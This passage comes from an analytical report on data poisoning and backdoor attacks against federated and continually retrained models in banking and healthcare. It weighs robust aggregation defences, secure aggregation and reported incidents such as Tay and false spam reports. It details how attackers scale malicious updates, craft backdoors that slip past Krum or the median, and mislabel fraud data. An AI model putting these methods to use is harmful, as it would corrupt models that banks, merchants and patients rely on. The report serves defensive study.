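1. The server sends every member the current model.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own records, typically for one to five passes through the data.
3. Each member sends back an update, which is the difference between its trained copy and the model it received.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to members with more records, and adds the result to the model.

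The dishonest member can try to poison the shared model in every round. It also receives the updated model each time, so it can check how well its last update worked and adjust the next one. *Cerberus* (2022), a study of a shared model that predicts security events, found that a backdoor worked better when attackers planted it in the last rounds than in the first, and attributes this to the model having nearly converged by then. In the hospital and bank experiments below, the model changes every round but each member's records stay the same. These experiments therefore test repeated influence on a model, but without the new records and delayed labels of a system in daily use.

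A member can attack by poisoning its own records and then training on them as normal, which a single employee could do without touching the training software. It can also send a manipulated update that no real training produced, which *SpyShield*, a paper on defences, calls model poisoning. Model poisoning gives the attacker more power, because they can multiply the update until it outweighs everyone else's. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) used this method to plant a backdoor through a single member. In finance, *When AI Meets Wall Street* warns that one bank's updates could lower the detection rate for a chosen type of laundering, creating a "safe passage" through every bank that uses the model.

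Belonging to the federation also helps an attacker evade the shared model. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker who takes over one of five medical institutions can read the model's parameters there and use them to craft misleading images. In the bank simulation, attackers with an exact copy of the detector stole far more than those without one. Federated learning gives every member such a copy.

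### One dishonest member among ten

Suppose ten banks each send an update for one parameter, and the updates are averaged with equal weight. Nine banks are honest and send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1.0. The tenth sends −11, which brings the average of all ten to −0.2, so the parameter moves the wrong way. If the tenth bank knows roughly what the others will send, it can produce any average *r* by sending 10*r* − 9.

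Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of extreme updates:

| Rule | Result when the tenth bank sends −11 | Results the tenth bank can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.2 | Any number |
| Median (the middle of the sorted values) | 0.95 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest value) | 0.96 | 0.96 to 1.04 |

The server applies the median or trimmed mean to each parameter separately. Krum, another common rule, selects one member's entire update. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest total, which in this example is 1.0. *SoK* (2025), a survey of poisoning defences, describes several successors. Multi-Krum averages the few updates with the smallest totals. Bulyan uses Krum to select a set of updates, then for each parameter averages the values closest to the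 median.

The remaining influence is small, but an attacker can exert it every round. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) designed updates to defeat Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. These updates generally caused much more error than random noise. A defence that withstands noise may therefore fail against an attacker who knows the aggregation rule.

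### Noisy scans from one of four hospitals

The clearest medical test uses a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, which radiotherapy planners can use to calculate doses without scanning the patient again. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) trained the model for 20 rounds on data from four centres with 14 to 29 patients each. They poisoned one centre at a time by blending random noise into its scans, and compared averaging with the median as ways to combine the centres' updates.

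The table gives the mean error on patients from a fifth centre that took no part in training. Errors are in Hounsfield units, the CT density scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

| Poisoned centre | 100% noise, averaging | 100% noise, median | 10% noise, averaging | 10% noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (15 patients) | 192 | 115 | 111 | 111 |
| B (14 patients) | 223 | 111 | 104 | 108 |
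| C (21 patients) | 624 | 124 | 119 | 109 |
| D (29 patients) | 787 | 131 | 121 | 109 |
| None | 107 | 109 | 107 | 109 |

Without an attack, using the median barely increased the error. Under heavy noise, it prevented most of the damage, although the error with centre D poisoned was still about 20% above normal. Raggio and colleagues attribute the greater damage from centres C and D to their larger share of the data. If a server weights members by the number of records they report and can't verify that number, a dishonest member could also exaggerate it.

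Replacing every scan with noise is a crude attack that the poisoned hospital would probably notice. At 10% noise, the median clearly helped when hospital C or D was poisoned, but not when A or B was. Raggio and colleagues suggest that noise this light may look like ordinary differences between scanners. They also worry that routine quality checks, which test whether the anatomy looks plausible, could miss small density errors that go straight into the dose calculation.

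In another healthcare experiment, *Privacy-preserving multimodal federated learning pipeline for cyber-resilient healthcare systems* varied the share of malicious members from zero to 30%. The proposed system's score fell from 0.953 to 0.879, while the best alternative's fell from 0.928 to 0.814. The systems also used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust aggregation.

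### Backdoors and the choice of rule

A backdoor is harder to filter out than noise because the attacker wants the model to keep working normally. In *Cerberus*, attackers who controlled 37 organisations, about 1% of the total, got the backdoor to work 94% of the time, while precision on ordinary cases fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

The most informative comparisons of defences against backdoors come from outside medicine and banking, and their results differ on which rule is best. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) used four members. The backdoor worked 94.9% of the time with averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum. The median and trimmed mean are identical with four members because both average the two middle values. Raggio and colleagues also had four members, so their success against noise is no reason to expect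 the median to stop a backdoor in a group that small. They left Krum out because it needs more members. Krum's mathematical guarantee against one dishonest member requires at least five members, so it does not cover the aircraft result.

*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) tested aggregation rules on image data with 20 members, 10% to 40% of them dishonest. Krum and the paper's own rule stopped the backdoor, but the trimmed mean did not. The trimmed mean did better in *PVBRF-ID* (2026), which detects intrusions in oilfield networks. It cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%, while Multi-Krum stopped the backdoor in five runs and failed completely in the other five. Krum adopts one member's update whole. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* points out that an attacker can exploit this by submitting a backdoored model close enough to the others for Krum to select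 it.

A hospital group therefore can't choose a rule from these results alone. It would have to test its own model with its own number of members, including cases with a planted trigger.

### Attacks on simulated banks

There is less evidence on payments. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026) simulates five banks with synthetic payments. Its co-authors include staff of J.P. Morgan, the Bank of New York and the Royal Bank of Canada. It assumes that all five banks are honest and does not test poisoning. *FedGraph-VASP* (2026), which looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions, also does not cover malicious updates.

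Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, simulated an attack on synthetic data meant to resemble fraud detection and clinical risk scoring. Five of the 20 members reversed and doubled their updates in each of 60 rounds. The F1 score in the table combines the share of positive cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

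| Aggregation | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Averaging, under attack | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Trimmed mean, under attack | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with privacy noise, under attack | 65.1% | 0.119 |

The trimmed mean recovered only about half of the original F1 score. It dropped the six highest and six lowest of the 20 values for each parameter, so it always discarded at least seven values from honest members. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 70% of the cases were negative. A model that labelled every case negative would have been more accurate than the version with privacy noise. When fewer than about 20% of the members were dishonest, both averaging and the trimmed mean kept accuracy close to its normal level.

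### When an honest bank looks like an attacker

Banks can gain most from a shared model when each sees different fraud. In Roth and colleagues' simulation, the average F1 score rose from 0.643 for banks training alone to 0.903 for the shared model, largely because banks learned to recognise fraud types missing from their own data. But if only one bank has seen a new scam, its update will differ from all the others. In the ten-bank example, the median would suppress the −11 just as much if it came from an honest bank that had seen such a scam.

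Hu and Duan showed that a method that learns only from a stream can't always distinguish poison from genuine change. A server that compares members has a similar problem, because an attacker is harder to detect when the members differ more from one another. In *Cerberus*, the trimmed mean and Krum were ineffective when the organisations' data differed extremely.

Mohan, Charitha and G (2026), in *HEBAP-FDS*, measured how much a robust rule for combining updates can worsen fraud detection when nobody attacks. They divided real card payments among ten simulated banks, some with as few as 34 confirmed frauds. Averaging the banks' updates gave an F1 score of 86.2%, while a trimmed mean that dropped the top and bottom 10% of updates gave 78.8%. They conclude that the trimmed mean had discarded the fraud signals as outliers.

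Their own figures cast doubt on that explanation. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above genuine payments, was slightly higher with the trimmed mean (0.950 against 0.942). The model apparently still ranked frauds well but scored them below the alarm threshold, so a new threshold might have recovered much of the loss. The two systems may also have differed in more than the aggregation rule. Still, a bank that switched aggregation rules without checking its threshold could miss more fraud or raise more false alarms.

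One response is to share less of the model. Mohan and colleagues had the banks train the early layers jointly while each kept its own final layer, and the F1 score rose to 88.5%. A dishonest member can't directly alter another bank's final layer in this setup, but it can still corrupt the shared layers, and Mohan and colleagues did not test such an attack. Nayak describes another response, in which the server keeps a small set of trusted records and checks updates against them. Regulated institutions may find it hard to assemble that set, which would need to include the rare cases that make honest members look unusual.

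### Encryption hides the updates

Keeping records at each institution doesn't keep them fully private. Raggio and colleagues showed that a server could use hospitals' updates to tell whether a particular patient's scans were in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored between 0.92 and 0.99. With secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, it scored between 0.23 and 0.56.

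Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, explain how this works. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 0.9 and −11. A and B share the number 57, A and C share 20, and B and C share 33. The server receives:

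- from A: 1.0 + 57 + 20 = 78.0
- from B: 0.9 − 57 + 33 = −23.1
- from C: −11 − 20 − 33 = −64.0

The sum is −9.1, as it would be without the secret numbers. But the server can't detect that C sent an extreme update, and the median of the three disguised values is meaningless. Raggio and colleagues present secure aggregation and the median as complementary defences but tested them separately. A hospital group can't combine the two if it uses ordinary secure aggregation, because the server doesn't receive the individual values needed to calculate the median.

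Panth and Nigam add a tag to each disguised update so that the server can detect updates that don't match their tags. In their simulation with ten banks and real card transactions, the system rejected a malformed update in round 10 and kept learning, while an unprotected model never recovered. They acknowledge that a harmful update with a correct tag would pass, so the check protects against tampering and faults more than against a dishonest bank that follows the protocol.

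Their system also divides the banks into small random groups, and the secret numbers cancel within each group, so a server could compare group totals. With ten banks in two groups of five, the comparison would show only that the totals differ. In a larger network that reshuffles its groups every round, the server might gradually identify a member whose groups keep producing odd totals, though each comparison would also reveal a little more about the honest members.

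*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) combines reputation scores with a way to recover after an attack, without inspecting individual updates. With one attacker among 12 members, the attacker's reputation stayed around 0.05 and the honest members' at 0.85 or higher. The attacker sent random noise or reversed updates, both of which visibly harm the model. Such a system might not detect a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact.

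*PVBRF-ID* tries more directly to filter updates while keeping them private. It still let every plain backdoor through, because the malicious updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as honest ones. Combining a limit on update size with random noise cut the backdoor's success rate to about 15% and lowered F1 by about 0.03, but neither measure worked alone. The trimmed mean cut the success rate to about 5%, but it required the updates to be visible.

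In Nayak's experiment, by contrast, noise made the defence much worse, because it blurred the difference between honest and dishonest updates that the trimmed mean relies on. The two results are compatible because the attacks differed. Noise can drown out a faint backdoor, but it can also help a large, crude attack get past a filter. An institution that adds noise for privacy should therefore retest its poisoning defence with the noise on.

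Hidden updates also make it harder to identify the attacker afterwards. In a hypothetical scenario, Abtahi and colleagues project that a hospital could make a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers for more than a year before anyone noticed. They propose that data stewards at each institution track which members' local models disagree most with the rest, but nobody has validated this in practice, and it would again require access to the individual models.

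## What has been documented in deployed systems

The attacks described so far were all calculations, experiments or hypothetical scenarios, but people have also tried to manipulate deployed learning systems. The best-known cases involve a spam filter, a chatbot and a malware-scanning site. None of the published accounts of these cases proves that the attackers changed a model by poisoning its training data.

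### Gmail, Tay and VirusTotal

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports that messages in their spam folders are not spam. Bursztein, of Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that the most advanced spammer groups exploit this by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018.

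The campaigns of false reports that Bursztein describes against Google's spam filter are label flipping by people with no access to Google's systems. They are good evidence that criminals will organise to poison a commercial classifier. But Bursztein calls them attempts, and he doesn't report that the filter let more spam through afterwards. He also doesn't say how Google spotted the campaigns or whether the false reports ever reached a training set.

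Spammers also have an easier job than the thief in the bank simulation, who has to hope the customer won't dispute a payment. A spammer with enough Gmail accounts can supply the false labels directly, and Bursztein describes busy black markets where criminals buy such accounts.

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within 24 hours because users had got it to post racist and abusive messages. The US research organisation MITRE lists this as a poisoning incident in *ATLAS* (2020), its regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to *ATLAS*, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users of the forum 4chan skewed those data with a "repeat after me" command. Anyone on Twitter could take part, and the results were easy to notice because Tay's replies were public.

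It is less clear how much Tay had learned. A "repeat after me" command makes a chatbot post abuse even if its model never changes. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that some of the offensive tweets came from such requests and that others were Tay's own. It quotes a Microsoft executive, Peter Lee, who blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that Microsoft did not identify. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes Tay as first parroting users and later generating offensive posts itself. The later posts could have come from poisoned training, or from offensive language in the original training data that the model reproduced when provoked. Nobody quoted in these accounts compares Tay's model before and after the attack.

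The third case, which MITRE dates to 2020, involves VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files and antivirus products scan them. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many of the samples had appeared on VirusTotal within a short time. They shared 74% to 98% of their code and had the same compile time. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce mutated copies of a real piece of ransomware. Many of the copies didn't run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as that ransomware family.

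MITRE concludes that the copies poisoned the dataset from which detection models learn, but it doesn't name a model that trained on them or a later decision that changed as a result. The vendors' labels don't show that either happened, because a detector that looks for similar code would flag a near-copy of known ransomware without any retraining. The attacker and the motive are unknown. MITRE's entry cites no published report. The matching entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), credits the same McAfee team and adds no new evidence, so the two entries count as one observation.

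All three attacks used features that were open to the public, so outsiders can get data into some training streams. To show that the data changed a model, the operator would have to retrain it without the suspicious samples and compare the two versions.

### No confirmed case in a bank or hospital

The July 2026 version of ATLAS contains 68 case studies. Those numbered 1 to 43, 66 and 67 include no poisoned fraud model at a bank and no poisoned clinical model at a hospital. The list of verified research and incidents in *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, includes none either. This search did not cover the remaining ATLAS entries, the AI Incident Database, regulators' notices or the news, any of which might contain a case.

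Security companies sometimes use the word "poisoning" loosely. Trend Micro researchers found more than 8,000 private container registries, which store packaged software, exposed on the internet. About 70% allowed outsiders to write to them, and the registries held over 1,000 different AI models, so an attacker could have replaced a model with a tampered version. Trend Micro says the resulting case study in MITRE's ATLAS is based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classifies it as an exercise and mentions no attacker who altered a model.

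In July 2026, someone used a malicious dataset to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Vectra AI points out that this was a break-in through a dataset file, not an attack on what a model learned.

Ganda writes in *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning* that Microsoft discovered an attack on its Azure fraud-detection system in March 2024. Attackers had supposedly injected 340,000 false transaction records over six months, lowered the system's accuracy from 94% to 67% and got $12 million in fraudulent payments through. This would be the missing documented case of poisoning in a deployed system if it were true. Ganda, who runs a technology consultancy in Sydney, lists a Microsoft Security Blog post among the sources but quotes nothing from it.

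The accuracy figure is also odd. Fraud is so rare that a detector that missed all of it would still classify more than 99% of payments correctly. An accuracy of 67% would mean the system was wrongly flagging about a third of honest customers, and Microsoft would have noticed that well before six months had passed. The number makes more sense as the share of frauds caught, but the post doesn't define it. Without a first-hand account from Microsoft, the story can't count as a confirmed incident.

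### The claim that poisoning hits 23% of systems a year

The same post states that poisoning affects 23% of production machine-learning systems every year, and credits "IBM's 2024 AI Security research". IBM's best-known security study, its annual report on data breaches, is an unlikely source, because IBM (2025) described the 2025 edition as the first to study AI security.

The post's other numbers give further reason for doubt, because they repeat the same digits in a way that unrelated measurements rarely do. The post cites 340,000 poisoned records, average losses of $340 million and 340 metrics that Microsoft monitors. Besides the 23% of systems, it cites a 23% rise in confidence scores and 23 compromised models found by financial institutions. The 23% figure for systems also has no primary source, so it is not reliable.

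IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) implies a much lower figure for a different population, organisations that had suffered a data breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach that involved an AI model or application, and 15% of that group reported data poisoning, which is about 2% of the breached organisations. This is not a rate for all organisations or all models, and IBM doesn't separate out fraud detectors or clinical tools. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), which summarises the 2026 edition, reports that the share with an AI-related breach rose to roughly one in five of the 602 organisations covered, but it gives no figure for poisoning.

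BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning* reports that a quarter of the organisations surveyed by the company IO said they had experienced data poisoning. That is about twelve times the share implied by IBM's figures, even though IBM surveyed only organisations with a known breach. Both surveys rely on self-reporting, and respondents may use "poisoning" as loosely as some vendors do.

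Vectra AI looked for a rate of data poisoning in the World Economic Forum's 2026 cybersecurity outlook, the SANS Institute's 2026 AI survey, Stanford's 2026 AI Index and published surveys by the research firms Gartner, Forrester and IDC, and found none. The company sells protection against cyberattacks, so it would have had good reason to quote a rate if it had found one.

### What is known about intrusions into hospitals

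In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) examine what the many conventional cyberattacks on hospitals could mean for clinical AI. They compiled 1,214 records covering 2017 to 2024 on 25 hacker groups, 14 malware families and five campaigns known to have targeted healthcare. Each record describes one technique used by one of these 44, such as sending a malicious attachment, so the total is not a count of break-ins. Most of the information comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking techniques.

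The cases observed in the study involved ordinary computer systems. In twelve of the 44, intruders logged in with valid accounts, so their traces looked like normal staff activity. Five campaigns lasted between 61 and 731 days, averaging 517. An intruder with that much time and access might well be able to alter patient records that a hospital later uses for training, but the study reports no case of this.

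Its trends over time are less reliable. Rahi and colleagues date each technique by when MITRE created the entry for the group that used it, which can be long after the attack. They also give two different figures for the share of techniques meant to avoid detection, 15% to 20% in the results and more than a quarter in the discussion.

The connection to AI is an inference, stronger in some parts than in others. MITRE has published 33 cross-references between ATT&CK and ATLAS, which identify conventional techniques that also work against AI systems. Rahi and colleagues matched the remaining techniques themselves by comparing the attackers' general aims, and they acknowledge that these links are weaker. Only six of their 23 top-priority techniques have a MITRE cross-reference. Even those cross-references show only that a technique could be useful against a model, not that anyone who broke into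 a hospital used it that way.

Rahi and colleagues cite laboratory attacks, such as BadCLM, that poison health-record models. They observe that existing threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on such demonstrations, but they argue that hospitals face "the same adversary operating against a larger attack surface".

That is plausible for the theft of data or models, but less so for poisoning. Many of the groups in the study are ransomware gangs or state-sponsored spies, who would gain little from making a sepsis score slightly worse. Ransomware gangs get paid because the hospital knows it has been attacked, and spies want to copy records, not change them. An insider who wants to hide mistakes, or a company whose product competes with the one a model recommends, would have a clearer motive, but a catalogue of hacker groups is unlikely to include either.

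### How much the missing reports mean

Banks and hospitals may well neither recognise nor report most poisoning, so the lack of confirmed cases is not necessarily reassuring. A poisoned model's errors can look like ordinary drift. When a thief empties a customer's account, the bank books the loss as fraud whether the detector missed the payment because it looked normal or because earlier payments had changed the model. In a hospital, as Rahi and colleagues note, the damage might appear only as slightly worse advice to clinicians, with no event for the security team to investigate.

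To tell the difference, an operator needs the training data behind each version of the model, and few operators seem to have the necessary controls. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, IBM found that only 32% audited their models regularly and 30% had robust checks on training data. Among all breached organisations, 8% didn't know whether the breach had involved an AI model.

The known cases were also easy to notice. Tay posted its replies in public, the files on VirusTotal arrived in a burst with identical compile times, and the spammers sent false reports in bulk. A real attack on the scale of the bank simulation, about a hundred transfers over two months, would be much harder to notice.

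How strongly a lack of public reports suggests that attacks are rare depends on how likely each attack is to be reported. If each successful poisoning attack has an independent probability *p* of being recognised and made public, the probability that *n* attacks produce no report is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, a hundred attacks would almost certainly produce at least one report, and a lack of reports would be good evidence that there had been fewer than about 30 attacks. If *p* is 1%, a hundred attacks would produce no report 37% of the time, and a lack of reports would be good evidence only that there had been fewer than about 300. Nobody has measured *p* for banks or hospitals. The calculation also assumes a thorough search of the places where a report might appear.

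Some poisoning may happen unintentionally, when a fraudulent payment that nobody disputes enters the training set labeled as genuine. A bank would have no reason to report this as an attack, and it wouldn't appear in any incident database.

A simpler explanation for the lack of reported poisoning cases is that criminals have easier methods. Several cases in ATLAS involve people who made large sums by fooling an automated check that did not change. From 2018, two people in China defeated the facial recognition that protected a local tax system. They bought identity details and photographs on the black market, turned the photographs into videos and fed them to the system through modified phones. They collected $77 million with fake invoices.

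In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He forged driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs and wore the same wig in each matching selfie. He received at least $3.4 million before he was caught and sent to prison. Criminals can buy ProKYC, a tool that produces fake identity documents and deepfake videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services.

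These methods give an immediate result, whereas a poisoner has to wait for the next retraining and can't be sure it will help. Evasion also seems to work well enough against banks without poisoning, judging by Carminati and colleagues' attacks on detectors that never retrained. Bursztein describes a similar market in malware, where underground services test malicious files against antivirus products until none detects them.

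The comparison isn't entirely fair, because evasion is easier to discover. The false claims in California left forged licences and payment records, and led to a prosecution. A poisoned model might leave no evidence that an investigator would recognise, so a catalogue of known incidents will underrepresent poisoning relative to evasion.

Still, the two explanations are compatible, and the Gmail campaigns suggest that poisoning is worthwhile when attackers must get past the same model repeatedly. Spammers face the same filter every day and can submit false labels easily, so even a small change in the filter could benefit them over millions of messages. A gang that plans to steal from the same bank for months has a comparable reason to poison the bank's next model, while a thief who expects to empty one account and disappear does not.

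## Which operating settings are most exposed

The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter could supply both the samples and the labels, whereas a thief who makes a bank transfer controls only the sample. Differences like this probably affect an operator's exposure more than the type of model does. Six questions help to compare settings:

1. Who can add samples to the training stream?
2. Who sets the labels?
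3. How late do the true labels arrive, if they arrive at all?
4. How soon does the operator update the model?
5. What share of the relevant cases can an attacker supply?
6. How visible is the harm?

The third and fourth questions are linked because a model that trains before the true outcome is known trains on a provisional label. In the card system measured in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, the operator had blocked 30% of defrauded cards after one day. If the operator labelled every undisputed payment as genuine at that point, the frauds on up to 70% of those cards would enter the training set with the wrong label. If it waited ten days, most of the frauds would be labelled correctly.

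The relevant cases in the fifth question are those that resemble the decision the attacker wants to change, such as one customer's past payments or the few patients with a rare disease.

### Payments that nobody checks

Investigators check very few card payments. The larger dataset used by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues contains 54.8 million online payments over 296 days, or about 185,000 a day, of which about 440 were fraudulent. They agreed with their industrial partner to assume that investigators could check up to 100 cards a day. Nearly all labels therefore depend on whether the cardholder complains within the waiting period, which is one month in the researchers' example.

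A fraud that slips through this way may count for little in training. To keep the classifier from labelling every payment genuine, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train each tree of a random forest on all the known frauds and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments. At a fraud rate of 0.24%, each tree uses only about one in 400 of the genuine payments.

Suppose a gang gets 100 frauds labelled "genuine" into a training set that also contains 50 similar frauds with the right label. A model trained on all the data would see twice as many "genuine" as "fraud" labels among these payments. Each tree in the forest would get all 50 correct labels and an average of 0.25 false ones. Giving more weight to each payment labelled "fraud" has much the same effect. This further supports Lunghi and colleagues' doubts about poisoning card-fraud models.

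The protection is weaker for labels from investigators. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues propose a design in which a separate classifier learns only from investigators' verdicts and contributes half of the final score. Fraud is much more common among these verdicts, so the training procedure discards fewer of the payments labelled genuine. A thief who has taken over the victim's phone number as well as the card could answer the investigator's call and confirm the payment. That false label could enter training the same day, alongside hundreds of other verdicts rather than 185,000 payments. The researchers did not test such an attack.

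The cardholder's own history is also exposed. In the measurements of blocking delays, more than 90% of the defrauded accounts had at least one more payment within a day of the first fraud. The cardholder probably made some of these payments, but a thief often has time for several before the bank blocks the card, which may be enough to start shifting the cardholder's profile.

New accounts give attackers more control over the label. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes fraudsters who open many accounts to learn which details get past the current model, then abandon most of them. An abandoned account may look fraudulent but has done nothing that would justify closing it, so the operator may label it legitimate. The paper suggests that fraudsters might do this deliberately to poison the data, but it cites no observed case. If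 this works, the attacker only has to open accounts and leave them unused, and there is no victim to complain.

### False disputes and honest merchants

A customer who has received an order can tell the bank that someone else made the payment. If the bank accepts the claim, it refunds the customer by taking the money back from the merchant (a chargeback), and the payment enters the training data as fraud. Most people who do this presumably just want free goods, but the false label has the same effect on the model whatever their motive. A competitor or an extortionist could organise such claims to poison the model.

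The method that dilutes false "genuine" labels also amplifies false "fraud" labels, because each tree is trained on every payment labeled fraud but only a small sample of those labeled genuine. Suppose a shop takes 2,000 card payments a month, of which four are fraudulent, and the overall fraud rate is also 0.2%. Each tree would be trained on the four frauds and about four of the shop's genuine payments. If 20 customers each falsely dispute a purchase, each tree gets 24 "frauds" and still only about four genuine payments. The merchant's identity is one of the basic variables in card data, so the model could learn to treat the shop as high-risk after customers falsely dispute 1% of its payments.

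False fraud labels can also take effect sooner than labels for genuine transactions. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraud labels tend to arrive quickly, while most transactions are labeled genuine only after a fixed waiting period. A model that learns from each label as it arrives could therefore learn from false disputes against a shop weeks before it learns from the same shop's honest payments.

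A merchant can contest a chargeback with proof of delivery. Besides returning the money, the bank then has to correct the training record and retrain the model to undo the damage. If the detector has meanwhile started rejecting the merchant's customers, and the bank counts those rejections as fraud, the original error produces new labels that seem to confirm it.

These attacks mainly cause false alarms, so they are more useful for harming a merchant or making a detector unusable than for stealing from accounts. The harm is fairly visible because a shop whose customers can't pay will complain.

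### When banks share fraud data

Banks exchange reports of suspicious accounts, merchants and devices so that a thief caught by one bank can't simply move to the next. Sharing accurate reports shortens the label delay for all of them, but it also spreads the error when a report is false.

Suppose bank A wrongly reports a merchant to a shared database after a series of false disputes. Banks B, C and D see the report, reject payments to the merchant and report their rejections. The database now contains four reports from four banks, all based on the same disputes. A model that uses the number of reports as a feature will treat them as independent evidence.

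Correcting the error is slow because the other three reports remain even if bank A withdraws its own. Models trained on them keep the error until their operators remove the records and retrain. A bank that trains on the past 90 days of data could be affected for three months. To prevent this, the database would have to record which reports are based on earlier ones.

Sharing data also lets an attacker target the member with the weakest checks. A gang could build a clean history for its accounts at that bank, then use the history at stricter banks. The gang's share of all the records may be tiny, but if only one bank has customers of a certain kind, the gang could supply most of the examples of that kind that the other banks learn from. These risks are inferred from how shared data works. The experiments on jointly trained models tested dishonest members, not honest banks that pass on a false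 label.

### What random checks would cost

A bank that checks only its most suspicious payments never learns whether the ones its model rates as safe are fraudulent, and those are the ones a poisoner uses. By also checking some payments at random, it could find out and avoid biasing its estimate of the model's accuracy. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* calls this "stochastic auditing". It distinguishes the bias that arises when the availability of labels depends on the model's decision from the out-of-date estimates that result when labels merely arrive late.

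*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) calculates how many checks a bank would need before it could safely let a model approve or block payments by itself. It first proves that no rule based on the bank's records so far can guarantee a low error rate today without an assumption about how fast fraud changes. Until the labels for recently approved payments arrive, the records would be identical whether those payments were all genuine or all fraudulent, so any such rule would have to make the same decision in both cases.

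Deng's method therefore has the bank state such an assumption in advance. Suppose the bank accepts at most 1% fraud among approved payments, assumes that this share can grow by 0.01 percentage points a day, and has audit results that are 30 days old on average. It must allow 0.3 percentage points for growth since the audits, so the audits have to show with high confidence that the share was below 0.7%. An attacker can break the assumption by timing a burst of fraud for the days after the audit. If the bank has underestimated the daily growth, the guaranteed limit rises by the shortfall multiplied by the average age of the audits, so more recent audits keep the increase smaller.

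The method requires a lot of manual review. On public card data from the payment company Worldline, with simulated audits and no allowance for change, it let the model decide 67.4% of cases, but staff still had to review 46% of all payments. For the 185,000 payments a day in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, that would be about 85,000 reviews a day.

A bank that only wants a chance of noticing poison needs far fewer checks, especially for account transfers. The simulation by Paladini and colleagues used 475,767 transfers over five months, or about 3,150 a day, so checking 1% at random would take about 32 calls a day. An attacker who made 114 transfers would have a 68% chance of having at least one checked. Checking 1% of the card payments would take 1,850 calls a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests for checks that serve only to improve the model, because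 each one would replace a check on a more suspicious payment.

### How many clinical tools learn in use

The evidence suggests that few clinical tools keep learning while in use, though it includes no direct count. The review by Saelmans and colleagues found updates to only seven of 56 prognostic models in clinical use. A model can be updated without learning continuously, so seven is closer to an upper limit than a count of continuously learning models in that sample. The other 49 were in effect locked, as far as the published record shows. The FDA also described the AI software it had cleared by 2019 as typically locked, but that description is old and gives no percentage.

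Four of the seven updates were recalibrations, which give a poisoner little to work with. A typical recalibration keeps the model's original score *s* and fits only two numbers, *a* and *b*, in

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × *s*

As long as *b* is positive, patients stay in the same order of risk. An attacker can make everyone look healthier or sicker, but can't make the tool miss one chosen patient while scoring the others normally. If a dishonest employee removed the diagnosis from a fifth of all sepsis records, the recalibrated risks would fall by about a fifth on average. A patient whose risk should be 10% might then get a score of 8% and drop below the alarm threshold. However, removing that many diagnoses without being noticed would be hard.

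A full refit gives an attacker more opportunity, and so does a language model that learns from clinicians' feedback. A doctor who corrects a drafted note or rates an answer supplies both the sample and its label. Often no later evidence would show that the correction was wrong, whereas a blood test may eventually reveal a missed infection. The feedback set may also be small, so one person could supply a noticeable share of it. Feedback tuning is therefore more exposed than a risk score on nearly every question except the first, because usually only staff can contribute. The number of hospitals that tune models this way is unknown.

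Medical imaging is moderately exposed. Outsiders seldom add scans to a training set, radiologists can reread the images, and biopsies sometimes settle the diagnosis months later. But developers often pool scans from many hospitals, and an attacker can add a trigger to an image that doesn't occur in unaltered scans.

### US and EU rules on updates

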